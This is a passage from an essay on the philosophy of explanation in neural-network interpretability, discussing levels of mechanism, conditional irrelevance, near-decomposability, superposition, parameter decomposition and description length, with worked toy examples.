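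Franklin-Hall considers whether a stricter version of stability would help. If components had to be as stable as possible, only fundamental particles would qualify. A more moderate rule would require a part's relevant properties to last wherever the whole's behaviour does. But a quarter-neuron's capacity to pass on the signal lasts as long as the neuron's capacity to send it, so this rule doesn't favour neurons over quarter-neurons. She compares the alternative of accepting whatever parts scientists use to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species.

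According to the cascade view, we should explain a phenomenon by the parts one level down. This advice has no clear meaning without a definition of a proper part. It also leads to what Franklin-Hall calls the stop problem. If opening the black box improves an explanation, opening the boxes inside should improve the explanation further, so a mechanist needs a reason to stop before reaching the atoms.

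A 40-layer language model can be divided into four blocks of ten layers. The text changes the first block's activations, which change the second's, and so on until the last block produces a word. Ablating a block changes the output, and changing the text changes the block's activations, so the blocks and the whole model are mutually manipulable. But this description explains almost nothing about how the model produced that word.

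A pluralist can point out that even these blocks are the right parts for some purposes. Engineers sometimes spread a model's layers over several processors, and if one processor fails, they need to know which block it was running. This makes quarter-networks less absurd, but it doesn't answer Franklin-Hall, who wants to know what makes some parts better than others once the question is fixed.

### Details that make no further difference

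The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver denies believing that more detail always improves an explanation. In 2020 he and Kaplan made the position more precise by treating what needs explaining as a contrast between what happened and what could have happened instead. Cao and Yamins quote a definition on which the complete mechanism for a contrast contains all the factors relevant to it and no others.

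Contrasts help select details. Suppose CLIP is shown a labelled apple and answers with the word on the label. The written word's greater influence explains why the answer wasn't "apple", while which word was written explains why it wasn't "toaster". But changing the network's weights can change either result. If the weights count as relevant, Craver and Kaplan's definition excludes irrelevant details but doesn't justify stopping at units or circuits.

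The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the account of causation that Craver uses, offers a better reason. His earlier work relied on proportionality, the idea that a cause should be neither too specific nor too general for its effect. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "the target was red" explains its pecking better than "the target was scarlet". In a companion paper, *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016), Franklin-Hall argued that proportionality, as defined, could not be used to choose between levels. In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), Woodward agreed that his definition was inadequate, revised it, and added the idea of conditional irrelevance.

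Let E be the effect, X a set of coarse variables and Y a set of fine ones. Then Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if:

1. for each variable in X, some intervention that changes it also changes E;
2. some intervention on Y changes E;
3. as long as X stays the same, no intervention on Y changes E.

When the fine variables Y determine both E and X, so that E = f(Y) and X = g(Y), the third condition means that f(Y) = f(Y′) whenever g(Y) = g(Y′). One can then calculate E from X alone. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of an atom's nucleus. The forces inside the nucleus affect chemistry, since atoms would not exist without them. But given a few quantities such as the nucleus's mass and charge, further details of what happens inside it make no difference to how the atom combines with others.

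In the exclusive-or networks, let Y be the two inputs and X their sum:

| Inputs | Sum | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, while network B's depends only on the size of the difference between them. A person's interests may determine which output they ask about, but not which coarse variable that output depends on.

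Weights can be conditionally irrelevant too. Suppose the first hidden unit of A has two incoming weights of u, where u is positive, and an outgoing weight of v. It contributes v × ReLU(ux1 + ux2) to the output, which equals uv × ReLU(x1 + x2). Changing u or v alone usually changes the output, but given their product, their separate values don't matter. An engineer worried about noise would need to know v itself. If a fault adds 0.1 to the unit's activation, the output rises by 0.1 when u and v are both 1, but by only 0.05 when u is 2 and v is 0.5. The same detail can therefore be irrelevant to one effect and relevant to another, as pluralists claim.

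Gurnee and colleagues came close to Woodward's test when they changed the part of a direction outside the J-space and stopped the change from acting through the J-space. The change rarely produced the intended answer, so for that task the part outside mattered little once the J-space was held fixed. The result counts only intended changes, so that part might have affected the answer in other ways. The J-space would be a poor coarse variable for explaining which language the model writes in, because the model's writing didn't depend on it in the same way.

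Woodward accepts that fine details may rarely be completely irrelevant once the coarse variables are fixed. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for partial irrelevance, where some of these details still matter and others don't. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network fits this description. Ablating everything except its five main frequencies slightly improved its performance.

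### Whether the calculation counts as an explanation

Conditional irrelevance doesn't rule out quarter-neurons, because if a chunk's state is defined by whether it will pass on the signal, the molecular details make no further difference to the release. Woodward can still prefer the textbook model, because he judges explanations partly by how many what-if questions they answer, and only the textbook model predicts what a drug that blocks sodium channels will do.

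By that standard, the atomic model should be better still. Woodward answers that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, not merely exist in principle. Richard Feynman helped to create the theory that governs electrons, but in the 1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity occurred. The answer may have been implicit in his theory, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for working it out. Nobody can produce the atomic model of a neuron, so it isn't an alternative to the textbook one.

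This answer is less useful for neural networks, because a computer can exhibit the whole calculation. Woodward also says that a derivation can count as exhibited even if people can't follow it. The weights and operations amount to a set of equations covering every input, much like the equations of physics. This would answer an objection he could make, that the calculation for one input doesn't display a pattern. He claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one when the extra details make no difference, which justifies using coarse descriptions of networks but doesn't show that they are necessary.

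Cao and Yamins add a requirement that makes intermediate mechanisms necessary. In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, they hold that an explanatory model must describe the causal relationships in its target and be intelligible, which they define as "cognitively manipulable", meaning that people can reason with it. The list of weights meets this second condition for network A but not for a language model.

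Someone who thinks the weights are enough can deny that an explanation must be intelligible. Colaço and colleagues report that philosophers disagree about this requirement. Craver and Kaplan, for instance, allow a model to be explanatory even if people barely understand it. Colaço and colleagues also point out that what scientists find intelligible changes as they get used to new ideas. The weights are enough if explaining means listing the causes, but if it means giving people something they can reason with, a large network needs a coarser description, and how coarse depends on who is asking.

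To choose the level, Cao and Yamins recommend finding the least detailed description that captures what matters for a capacity and still predicts the behaviour. Researchers should test it by running the model on new inputs. A diagram with one box for each visual area of the brain would almost certainly fail, because nobody could give it a photograph and get back the name of an object.

This rule deals with the quarter-network, which can't produce a word unless the state of each block is described in far more detail. It deals less well with the quarter-neuron, which runs well when it only has to predict whether a release occurs. The rule becomes stricter as the behaviour becomes richer or is specified more precisely. A model that matches a person's average accuracy at recognising objects may be too coarse to predict which pictures that person will get wrong.

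For large networks, the two requirements might conflict, because the least detailed description that still runs could be much too big for anyone to reason with. A person could then have an accurate model or an intelligible one, but not one that was both.

### Explanations that may need no mechanism

Some explanations work by showing that a phenomenon hardly depends on a system's inner parts. As Colaço and colleagues note, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that one can explain a system's behaviour by placing the system in a universality class, a group of very different systems that behave alike. One of their examples models a fluid as identical particles that hop between the points of a grid and collide. Real molecules don't behave this way, but on a large scale the model flows like a real fluid. Batterman and Rice think that such a minimal model explains the flow of real fluids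 because one can show that the details it gets wrong don't affect that flow.

The two-weight network in Saxe and colleagues' work might serve as a minimal model of learning. It shows why a network with a hidden layer learns strong patterns before weak ones, and larger linear networks with very different weights behave the same way. This explanation doesn't require identifying the parts of any of these networks. The equations don't hold exactly for ordinary networks, so anyone using the model as Batterman and Rice propose would first have to show that the difference doesn't matter.

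A minimal model explains why many systems have something in common. It can't explain why network A and network B give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5), because it is designed to leave out whatever distinguishes them. But it does show that some reasonable questions about why networks behave as they do have good answers that don't mention learned parts.

### Choosing a level by experiment

If the right level depended only on what people wanted to know, there would be no general answer to whether explanations require intermediate mechanisms. Hu and colleagues leave more of the choice to experiment. They treat the choice between units, circuits and population-wide patterns as a hypothesis, and recommend testing it at the neighbouring levels. A researcher who has found a unit that responds to a property should check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population without that unit,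 and one who has found a pattern across the population should check whether a small circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

Researchers then have to establish what each component does and how the components depend on one another, and experiments can easily mislead them. Suddenly silencing one area of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had disrupted the singing by disturbing other areas downstream. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead make the head look less important than it is, because later components may partly compensate for its loss. Patching can also give different results when researchers alter the input differently or use another measure of success.

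Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what stays the same in other conditions, such as after further training or from different starting weights, and then reconsidering the original hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues found that an algorithm can persist while individual attention heads take over one another's functions. A researcher who started with the heads would therefore have reason to move up to the level of the algorithm if they wanted an explanation that covered all of training. To repair one finished model, they would still need to know which heads implement the algorithm in that model.

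Pluralism therefore replaces the title question with several narrower ones, which can have definite answers. The weights are enough to establish what a network will output for a given input, and a minimal model may explain why many networks learn in the same order. Understanding which untested inputs will cause the same mistake probably requires coarse variables that describe what the network has learned. Those variables don't have to be parts. The explanation in Woodward's chemical example uses the nucleus's mass and charge, which aren't components of the nucleus, and the explanation of network A uses the sum of the inputs.

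A coarse explanation may not exist, even when we want one. Woodward points out that an effect may depend on a huge number of fine details, and that there may be no smaller set of variables that people could formulate or measure to replace them. If a network's behaviour is like that, the full calculation may be the only explanation anyone can give, even if it barely helps them understand the network.

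## Whether trained networks divide into parts with stable roles

Naming a network's parts does little to explain a behaviour that depends on a huge number of details at once, because what each part does changes when the others change. A mechanic can explain a car by its parts because the alternator still charges the battery after someone replaces the radiator. Explaining a neural network by its parts requires the same stability. Researchers who look for circuits expect training to produce parts with stable roles, while many who study patterns across the whole network doubt that it does.

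### Systems that nearly come apart

Few systems consist of completely independent parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described a weaker condition, calling a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact only weakly. His example, as Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises it, was heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building.

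Here is a made-up building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each. The numbers are rates of heat flow between cubicles, in degrees per minute for each degree of difference:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A, and at 14 and 6 in room B. After two minutes, the cubicles in each room are within 0.2 degrees of each other, but the rooms' averages still differ by almost 14 degrees. Over a few minutes, someone can explain what happens in room A and ignore room B. Over an hour, room B matters, but only through its average temperature, so room A would cool in the same way if both of B's cubicles had started at 10.

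If heat passed between the rooms as easily as within them, every number in the table would be 1. Temperature differences between the rooms would then fade as fast as differences inside them, and it would make as much sense to group A1 with B1 as with A2. The building would still have four cubicles that exchange heat, but no parts of intermediate size.

Simon also had an argument for expecting stable parts in nature. The University of Colorado's course notes *The Architecture of Complexity* outline his story of two watchmakers who build 1,000-part watches and are often interrupted by telephone calls. Tempus has to start over after each interruption, but Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Similarly, evolution makes faster progress if it can build on stable intermediate forms.

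This argument doesn't carry over well to neural networks. Training adjusts all the weights together, and engineers can resume an interrupted run from a saved copy. As He and colleagues mention, Simon's modules also let a system adapt one of them without affecting the rest. That might help a network that has to learn many tasks, but training won't necessarily produce such modules.

### Where decomposition breaks down

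In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists divide a system's work into tasks and assign those tasks to parts of the system. They regard these steps as useful rules of thumb that rest on the sometimes false assumption that nature is largely decomposable.

Biologists often discover the limits of the assumption gradually. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* gives the example of language. Many researchers thought Paul Broca had found the one brain area responsible for it. In 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas, but information still passed through his scheme in one direction. Researchers who then find feedback between areas have to describe an integrated system, in which an area's activity depends partly on its earlier effects on other areas.

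When interactions between parts dominate, it may be impossible to assign each part a task. According to Bechtel and Richardson, the classic response was to give up on mechanistic explanation and settle for describing the phenomenon accurately. Better mathematical models have since made it possible to explain the behaviour by the interactions of many simple components without giving each one a function. The three-bit memory network can be explained this way, because its fixed points depend on all of its units and no unit has to store a particular bit.

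### A microprocessor with known parts

Before concluding that a network has no parts, researchers need to know whether their methods would find parts that are there. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip whose parts nobody disputes, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, using registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

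Other researchers had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything that happened in it. They used the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. By subtraction, about 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that happen to matter for starting one game and not another, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". One can make the same mistake with exclusive-or network A. Its second hidden unit computes by how much the count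 exceeds one, but it looks like a detector for the input (1,1) because ablating it spoils only the answer there.

The other methods also found patterns that explain little about how the chip works. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct connection with brightness. Another analysis tested which regions' activity predicted activity in other regions. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these followed the chip's clock and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they don't reveal the cycle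 of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

People have drawn different lessons from this. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas says the aim was to show the shortcomings of current techniques. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the result to question whether examining a processor is the best way to discover the processes that govern behaviour. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) still cites it as evidence that a wiring diagram shows which parts can influence one another but not what the system computes.

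The result counts against removing one small piece at a time and recording only whether a complicated behaviour survives. It can't show that looking for parts is a mistake, because the chip has parts and engineers use them to explain it. Jonas and Kording think the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic. They also suggest that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to a region of the chip might be able to find an adder by looking for one.

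*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a clearer goal in response to the study. Researchers should be able to describe the system briefly, without storing a complete simulation of it, and to change its behaviour with small interventions, without swapping it for another system. A trained network is in one respect a harder case than the chip, because engineers drew the chip's block diagram before they built it, but a network may not have one.

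### More features than units

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the pieces a network's designers specified, though the most obvious candidates for its parts, are poor ones. Single units and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some of the information in language models may be spread across layers.

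One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. A layer with two units can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One can read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU.

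| Active features | Activations | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, with the second unit ablated | (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The method works perfectly for one feature at a time, but with two features the readings are too weak, and with three they vanish. Neither unit represents a feature by itself. Ablating the second unit has no effect on feature 1 but makes features 2 and 3 impossible to distinguish, so there is no simple way to say what the second unit is for.

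If superposition is common, researchers who study units one by one are dividing the network into the wrong parts. The directions may still be good parts. The three in the example interfere badly because they share a plane, but two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, where identical directions overlap by 1. Features with so little overlap would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, since each would disturb the others only slightly unless many were active together.

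Sharkey and colleagues caution that superposition may be a useful way of thinking about networks rather than a fundamental truth about them. They also point out that even a correct list of directions would describe the activations that a network's mechanisms work on, not the mechanisms themselves.

### Selective units and self-repair

Selectivity can be a poor guide to a unit's importance, even though a unit that responds to only one kind of input looks like a part with a clear role. According to Hu and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found this for image networks in 2018, as did Dipani and Ratan Murty in 2026. It can happen because a unit's effect depends on its weight as well as its activation. Suppose one unit has an activation of 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network multiplies it by 0.1 when computing the score for "cat". The unit raises a cat's score by 0.2 compared with a dog's.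 Another unit has an activation of 5 for cats and 4 for dogs, so it is hardly selective, but with a weight of 3 it raises a cat's score by 3, which is fifteen times as much.

Ablation tests importance more directly, but later components can partly make up for a missing attention head. Hu and colleagues report that Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input.

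A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a main component adds 4 to the score of the right answer. A later backup component adds ReLU(3 − m), where m is the main component's contribution:

| Ablated | Main component | Backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Main component | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating one component alone lowers the total by 1, and ablating the other alone doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 4. On an input where the main component adds only 2, the backup adds 1, and ablating the main component has no effect.

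What the backup adds depends on the main component, but this doesn't mean that the components lack stable roles. The backup follows the same rule throughout, and that rule explains all four rows. A hospital's emergency generator is also idle until the mains supply fails, yet it is a separate part with a definite job. Self-repair therefore shows that the effect of a single ablation may not reveal a component's role. It would be evidence against stable roles only if the rules kept changing when researchers disturbed other components.

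The same caution applies to removing whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott cite as evidence against studying components in isolation. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, which later layers take as input. Removing a layer therefore leaves the earlier layers' results available to later ones, which may be one reason the effect is often mild. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from experiments on individual layers that a layer is too coarse a unit for dividing up a network reliably.

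### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix (the table of weights between one set of activations and the next) into a sum of pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. The network needs only some of the pieces for any given input.

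For example, take a layer without a ReLU that turns (x1, x2) into (2x1 + x2, x1 + 2x2). One way to split it uses these two pieces:

Piece 1 reads x1 + x2 and adds 1.5 times the result to both outputs.

Piece 2 reads x1 − x2, adds half the result to the first output and subtracts half from the second.

The input (1, 1) needs only the first piece, because the second reads zero, and (1, −1) needs only the second. One could instead split the layer into a piece that reads x1 and a piece that reads x2. Then both inputs would need both pieces, but (1, 0) would need one piece instead of two. Both splits reproduce the weights exactly, so the better one depends on which inputs the network usually receives.

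*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method and tested it on three toy networks. One used superposition, one had to compress its computation, and one spread its representations across layers. Toy networks can serve the same purpose as the microprocessor, because researchers know some of their mechanisms in advance and can check whether a method finds them. The first version needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needed less compute, was less sensitive to its settings, and was better at finding the known mechanisms.

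The largest decomposition published so far appears to be the one by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who applied an improved method to a complete language model, though a small one. It had four layers and 67 million parameters. They looked for pieces, which they call subcomponents, with four properties:

1. Together, the subcomponents add up to the original weights.
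2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any given input.
3. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The third property directly tests whether parts interfere with one another. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test would count both as unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so under the third property both are needed. The property also rules out inventing a separate piece for every input, made to give the right output on that input alone. Such a collection would reproduce the network's answers without explaining anything, and it fails the test because switching on a few of the supposedly unnecessary pieces would ruin the output.

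A second neural network estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each word, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength and one with g = 0 may have any strength from zero to full. The method picks some of these multipliers at random. It also searches for the combination of multipliers that damages the output most, then adjusts the subcomponents to reduce that damage.

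Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. The method used only about 10,000 of them, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the number in use reflects something about the model, and not just how many subcomponents were available.

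Many subcomponents had recognisable roles, but they didn't match the architecture's own divisions. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents made the model draw on the words just before the current one. Researchers would normally credit this to the head that pays most attention to the previous word. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pair also had substantial weights in other heads, and that removing its contribution destroyed attention to recent words in every head that tended to attend to them moderately or strongly.

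The parts were only approximately separate. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model's average error in predicting text was 2.71 before the decomposition. Using only the subcomponents judged necessary raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Leaving the others in at random strengths gave an error of 2.84. So the subcomponents judged unnecessary did together improve the predictions, through an interaction that is weak but not negligible.

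Deliberate attacks did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the most harmful way to weaken the unnecessary subcomponents, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where zero means no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, since an attacker can combine many faint interactions in a way that would almost never arise otherwise. That is a fair reply if the goal is to remove or edit a few subcomponents, but it is less reassuring if the goal is to combine explanations of single outputs into an account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

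They also edited one subcomponent by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. They admit that they chose this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to predicting emotion. They could trace which subcomponents influenced which, but couldn't yet state how one subcomponent's activity determines the next one's, so they had candidate parts of a mechanism without a full account of how those parts work together.

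### What would count against parts

Failing to find parts is weak evidence that a network has none, as the microprocessor example shows. The evidence would be stronger if the same method reliably found the parts of networks with known mechanisms, including mechanisms spread across units and layers. Researchers would also have to choose a behaviour and a range of inputs, and try dividing the network in several ways, such as by attention heads, directions in the activations and pieces of the weights. The network would have no useful parts for that behaviour if, under every division, it needed nearly all of the pieces on nearly every input, or if what each piece did with its inputs changed unpredictably when researchers disturbed the others.

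Strong interaction between parts would not show that a network lacks parts with stable roles. Suppose a system multiplies ten numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. Changing any one of them from −1 to 1 flips the answer, either up or down depending on the other nine. But the system could have three parts: one that multiplies the first five numbers, one that multiplies the last five, and one that multiplies the two results. Each part would have a stable role, even though the first part's effect on the answer depends on the second part's output.

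If a network did fail these tests, that would refute the claim that its behaviour comes from parts of intermediate size with roles of their own. The network would still be a mechanism by the minimal definition, which doesn't require parts with clear boundaries, because its units and weights would still produce the behaviour by interacting. Researchers could explain it as Bechtel and Richardson describe for highly connected systems, by the interactions of simple components that have no individual functions.

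Most of the evidence for distributed organisation supports only the weaker conclusion that roles don't match the architecture's units, heads and layers. The pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent words is distributed in this sense, yet researchers can identify it, remove it and predict the result. *Cognitive Operations in Dynamically Active Brains* similarly argues that brain regions specialise while remaining integrated with one another, although some researchers reject any division of the brain into regions with distinct operations. The same may be true of trained networks. If so, a list of parts would be a good start on an explanation, but researchers would still have to work out how far each part depends on the rest.

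## Whether what a network has learned can be stated briefly

A network can have parts with stable roles and still be too complicated for anyone to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small language model used about 10,000 subcomponents. Describing each in a 20-word sentence would take 200,000 words, the length of two or three novels, and would still leave out how the subcomponents affect one another. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the small one. If nobody can shorten such a list, an explanation in terms of parts may exist but be of little use to people.

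### A terabyte and a paragraph

In their AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can briefly state what an advanced model has learned. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, which is less than a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built something far simpler instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

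Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that people can compress a model a great deal by keeping only its main features. But much of a model's complexity deals with rare cases that no simple rule gets right, and compression loses those cases. Since dangerous mistakes often happen in rare cases, a short explanation would fail where people most need it. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that looking for explanations leads people to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

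There is less to explain than the size of the file suggests. Many settings of the weights in exclusive-or network A give the same outputs, so some detail in the exact weights makes no difference to what the network does. Kästner and Crook add that the same patterns can recur many times within a network, which further reduces its complexity.

These savings may still leave far more than a paragraph. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, these take up 200 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short book, and nobody could read them as an explanation. But people understand things that take a book to explain, so the gap between a terabyte and a paragraph doesn't settle whether a network can be explained. A fairer test would weigh the length of an explanation against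 the mistakes it leaves.

### Counting mistakes as part of the length

Statisticians have a measure that does this, total description length. It treats an explanation as a message to someone who wants to reproduce the network's behaviour exactly. The message consists of the explanation and a list of corrections for every case the explanation gets wrong:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

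An explanation's length and its mistakes are both measured in bits, where one bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question. A long explanation with no mistakes can have the same total number of bits as a short one with many.

Take a made-up network that adds numbers modulo 113 and gets 120 of the 12,769 possible pairs wrong. Whenever the two numbers are equal it answers 0, which is wrong in 112 cases. The other 8 mistakes have no pattern. Picking out one of 113 answers takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, and picking out a pair takes twice as many, so each correction costs about 20.5 bits. Suppose that stating the rule for modular addition takes 200 bits, and that adding the exception for equal numbers takes another 100. To the nearest ten bits, the totals are:

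| Explanation | Its length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of all the answers | 87,090 | 0 | 87,090 |
| "It adds modulo 113" | 200 | 2,460 | 2,660 |
| "It adds modulo 113, but answers 0 if the numbers are equal" | 300 | 160 | 460 |

The longer rule is better than the shorter one because the extra clause takes less space than the corrections it replaces. So rare cases don't always rule out a short explanation. The 112 mistakes on equal numbers share a cause that can be stated in a few words, but the other 8 have to be listed one by one. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument depends on most of a model's rare cases having to be listed individually, like those 8.

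*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to explanations of neural networks. Since researchers know everything about the network, they don't have to minimise the total. They can choose how much error to tolerate and look for the simplest explanation within that limit. In the example, someone who can accept 200 wrong pairs needs only the 200-bit rule, and someone who can accept 10 needs the 300-bit one. An ordinary count of bits gives a disastrous mistake the same weight as a harmless one, but researchers can set a stricter tolerance for some inputs than for others, which partly answers the worry about danger.

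Gauderis and colleagues, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, require more of an explanation than correct outputs. It must have enough detail to reconstruct what each component does, up to the chosen tolerance. Without this requirement, one could describe every component as "a mathematical function", which is true but useless.

Dividing a network into parts can make its description much shorter. Suppose a function takes 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A table of its outputs has 2²⁰ entries, or 1,048,576 bits. If the function consists of one function of the first ten inputs, another of the last ten, and a third that combines their results, three smaller tables can describe it. They have 1,024, 1,024 and 4 entries, for a total of 2,052 bits, plus a few to specify how the functions connect.

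The division helps people only if they can make sense of the pieces. A reader can describe the first table in four or five words if it means "the picture contains an animal", but has to learn 1,024 arbitrary answers if it means nothing in particular. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a penalty for relating the pieces to human concepts, and count a new division as an improvement only if it saves more than it adds to this penalty. They concede that the penalty differs from person to person.

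Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem to argue that short descriptions should exist. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from pieces that each depend on a few variables, and the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the size of the input. This rules out exponential growth, but it doesn't guarantee a description short enough for a person to read. If the number of pieces grew with the square of the input size, a function with 1,000 inputs would need about a million. The argument is mathematical, and they leave the automatic search for short descriptions to future work.

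Networks that generalise tend to have shorter descriptions than networks that memorise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's description length typically falls during grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network, which learned modular addition, shows why. Listing the answers to its roughly 3,800 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while the method of adding angles fits on half a page. But arithmetic has a short rule to discover. Researchers have had to examine networks' internal workings to find out whether they learn anything so compact about photographs or language.

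### A curve detector described and rebuilt

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each unit in its early layers takes input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same unit at every position. Layer 3b has ten units that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover most orientations. Training rewarded the network only for naming what was in the photograph, not for finding curves.

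In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these units. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Its first units detect edges at particular angles. Later layers join the edges into rough lines, then into clearer lines and small curves, and layer 3b combines those into larger curves. In a passage that Kästner and Crook quote, the team say that the algorithm can be "described in just a few English sentences". The team then set the weights of a similar network by hand, and its units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and orientations.

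This goes some way towards passing Lillicrap and Kording's test, which asks whether people understand a trained network well enough to write one like it without training, because they do for one early step in recognising objects. It also weakens Hinton's argument. According to *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article from the same project, finding curves in natural photographs was a difficult and arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Researchers could nevertheless extract a simple rule for it from a trained network, so programmers' lack of such a rule did not show that none existed.

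But the test requires a whole image classifier, and a curve detector is only a small part of one. Someone who can build curve detectors by hand still has to work out how the later layers use them to recognise dogs and cars. It is also easier for a hand-built detector to respond correctly to drawn curves than to replace the original units while InceptionV1 classifies photographs.

The few sentences also leave out some of what the original units do. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. Nearly all the strongest responses were to curves, but strong responses were rare, and curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the unit's activation. The team attributed the rest to noisy pictures and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, some of which they found by tracing which parts of a picture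 had caused the response. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the response by several standard deviations. Nobody would expect that from the explanation "it detects curves", so the corrections in this case might be much longer than the explanation.

### Short algorithms in language models

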